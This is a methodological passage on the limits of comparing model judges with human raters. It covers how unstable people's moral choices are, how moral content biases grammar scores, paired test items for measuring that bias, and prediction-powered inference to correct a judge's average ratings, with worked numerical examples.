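Comparing a model with people assumes that people would give the same answers again. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) tested this with choices about who should receive a donated kidney. Participants compared pairs of hypothetical patients who differed in features such as the number of dependent children, the life years a transplant would add and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared twice in every session, in a new layout each time so that participants wouldn't recognise them.

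Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, the average rate of changed answers ranged from about 6% to 20%, depending on the comparison. People changed their answers least often when nearly every feature favoured the same patient, and more often when the features conflicted.

These rates limit how well any model can match a person. If someone departs from their usual choice 20% of the time, a model that always predicts the usual choice is right 80% of the time. If the departures are independent, two of the person's answers to the same question agree only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A model could therefore match a person's answers more often than those answers match each other, and the 20% it misses need not be real mistakes.

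People's answers can change for reasons other than noise. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer features over time, while others varied unpredictably. Models that the researchers trained on people's choices had error rates 5% to 16% higher for unstable participants than for stable ones. The choices alone don't show why someone's answers changed, and the best way to combine the answers depends on the reason. Averaging several answers works well if the person was tired, but if they have thought more carefully, the later answer should probably count for more, because an average would mix their considered view with one they have abandoned.

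Instability in people's ratings is less of a problem for Cho and colleagues' human baseline. About 41 people rated each sentence, so random changes mostly average out, and few people would change their minds about an act like selling fake cancer medicine. Instability would be a larger problem for a test of hard moral trade-offs.

### Reducing and correcting errors

Asking for one criterion at a time can reduce halo. In a follow-up test, Sunkavalli had six cheaper models score 125 essays, with a separate request for each of the five criteria instead of one request for all five. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models showed less halo.

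Separate requests can't remove every kind of entanglement, though. Cho and colleagues asked for grammar and morality ratings separately, and models such as Qwen2.5 7B still gave lower grammar ratings to sentences about crimes. Separate requests stop one score from influencing the next, but the model still reads the moral content of the text.

To test whether that content affects a judge, researchers need orthogonal test items of the same kind as the texts they want to rate. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, describe an efficient way to build pairs that differ in one respect. They wrote two templates identical except for one chosen element, had a language model fill the gaps, and copied the same text into the gaps that both templates shared. They checked 300 of the resulting 30,000 tests by hand and found three with flaws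 that could affect the result.

To adapt this method to value entanglement, a researcher could write two versions of a fundraising letter that differ only in whether the money is for a hospice or a criminal gang. If a judge rates the gang's letter lower for grammar, the difference measures the judge's moral bias in that kind of text. The researcher could then choose another judge or compare only texts with similar moral content. They could also subtract the moral slope times a moral rating from the grammar rating, since even Qwen2.5 7B rates morality much as people do. But a slope estimated from short sentences might not apply to letters or essays.

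A small set of human ratings can correct an average even if nobody knows what causes the judge's errors. This method is called prediction-powered inference. A model judge rates a large number $N$ of texts, people rate a smaller random sample of $n$ texts from the same source, and the judge rates those too. The estimate of the average human rating is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(x_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr)$$

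Here $f(x)$ is the judge's rating of a text and $y$ is the human rating. The first term is the judge's average rating, and the second corrects it by adding the judge's average error on the texts that people rated.

Suppose a model judge gives 10,000 responses an average of 4.0 for clarity. On another 100 responses, human ratings average 5.0 and the judge's average 3.8. The judge's ratings are 1.2 points too low on average there, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 responses is 4.0 + 1.2 = 5.2.

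The precision depends on how much the judge's errors vary, not on how large they are on average. If $s_f$ is the standard deviation of the judge's ratings and $s_d$ that of the differences between people and the judge, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_f^2}{N} + \frac{s_d^2}{n}}$$

With $s_f = 4$ and $s_d = 1.5$, the standard error is about 0.16, which gives a 95% interval of 5.2 ± 0.3. If the human ratings also have a standard deviation of 4, the 100 human ratings alone would give 5.0 ± 0.8. Without the judge, it would take about 660 human ratings to match the precision of the first interval.

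The savings are much smaller when the judge agrees poorly with people. Sunkavalli's figures imply that the human scores for the Brazilian essays had a standard deviation of about 180 points. Once each model's average error was removed, the typical remaining error was still about 160 points. The variance of the errors is about 79% of the variance of the scores, so even with unlimited model scores the correction would save only about a fifth of the human ratings. A judge whose ratings were as spread out as people's and correlated with them at 0.95 would save about nine-tenths.

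A comparison of two systems needs a separate correction for each. Suppose an entangled judge rates the grammar of a cautious system 0.4 points too high and that of a harmful one 0.4 points too low. If the human-rated outputs are pooled, with equal numbers from each system, the average error is zero, so the correction is also zero and the cautious system keeps an undue advantage of 0.8 points. If each system has its own sample of human-rated outputs, the corrections are −0.4 for the cautious system and +0.4 for the harmful one, which removes the bias.

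The method corrects average ratings, so it can show whether a trained model's responses have really improved, but it doesn't correct wrong scores for particular responses. People also need to rate new samples as training changes the responses, because the judge's average error may change too.

A new version of the judge also needs a new correction. To detect such changes, Sunkavalli proposes having the judge rescore a fixed set of essays at regular intervals. With 20 essays, this would have caught each of the four larger version shifts in the audit at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, of 19 points, would have taken about 100 essays.
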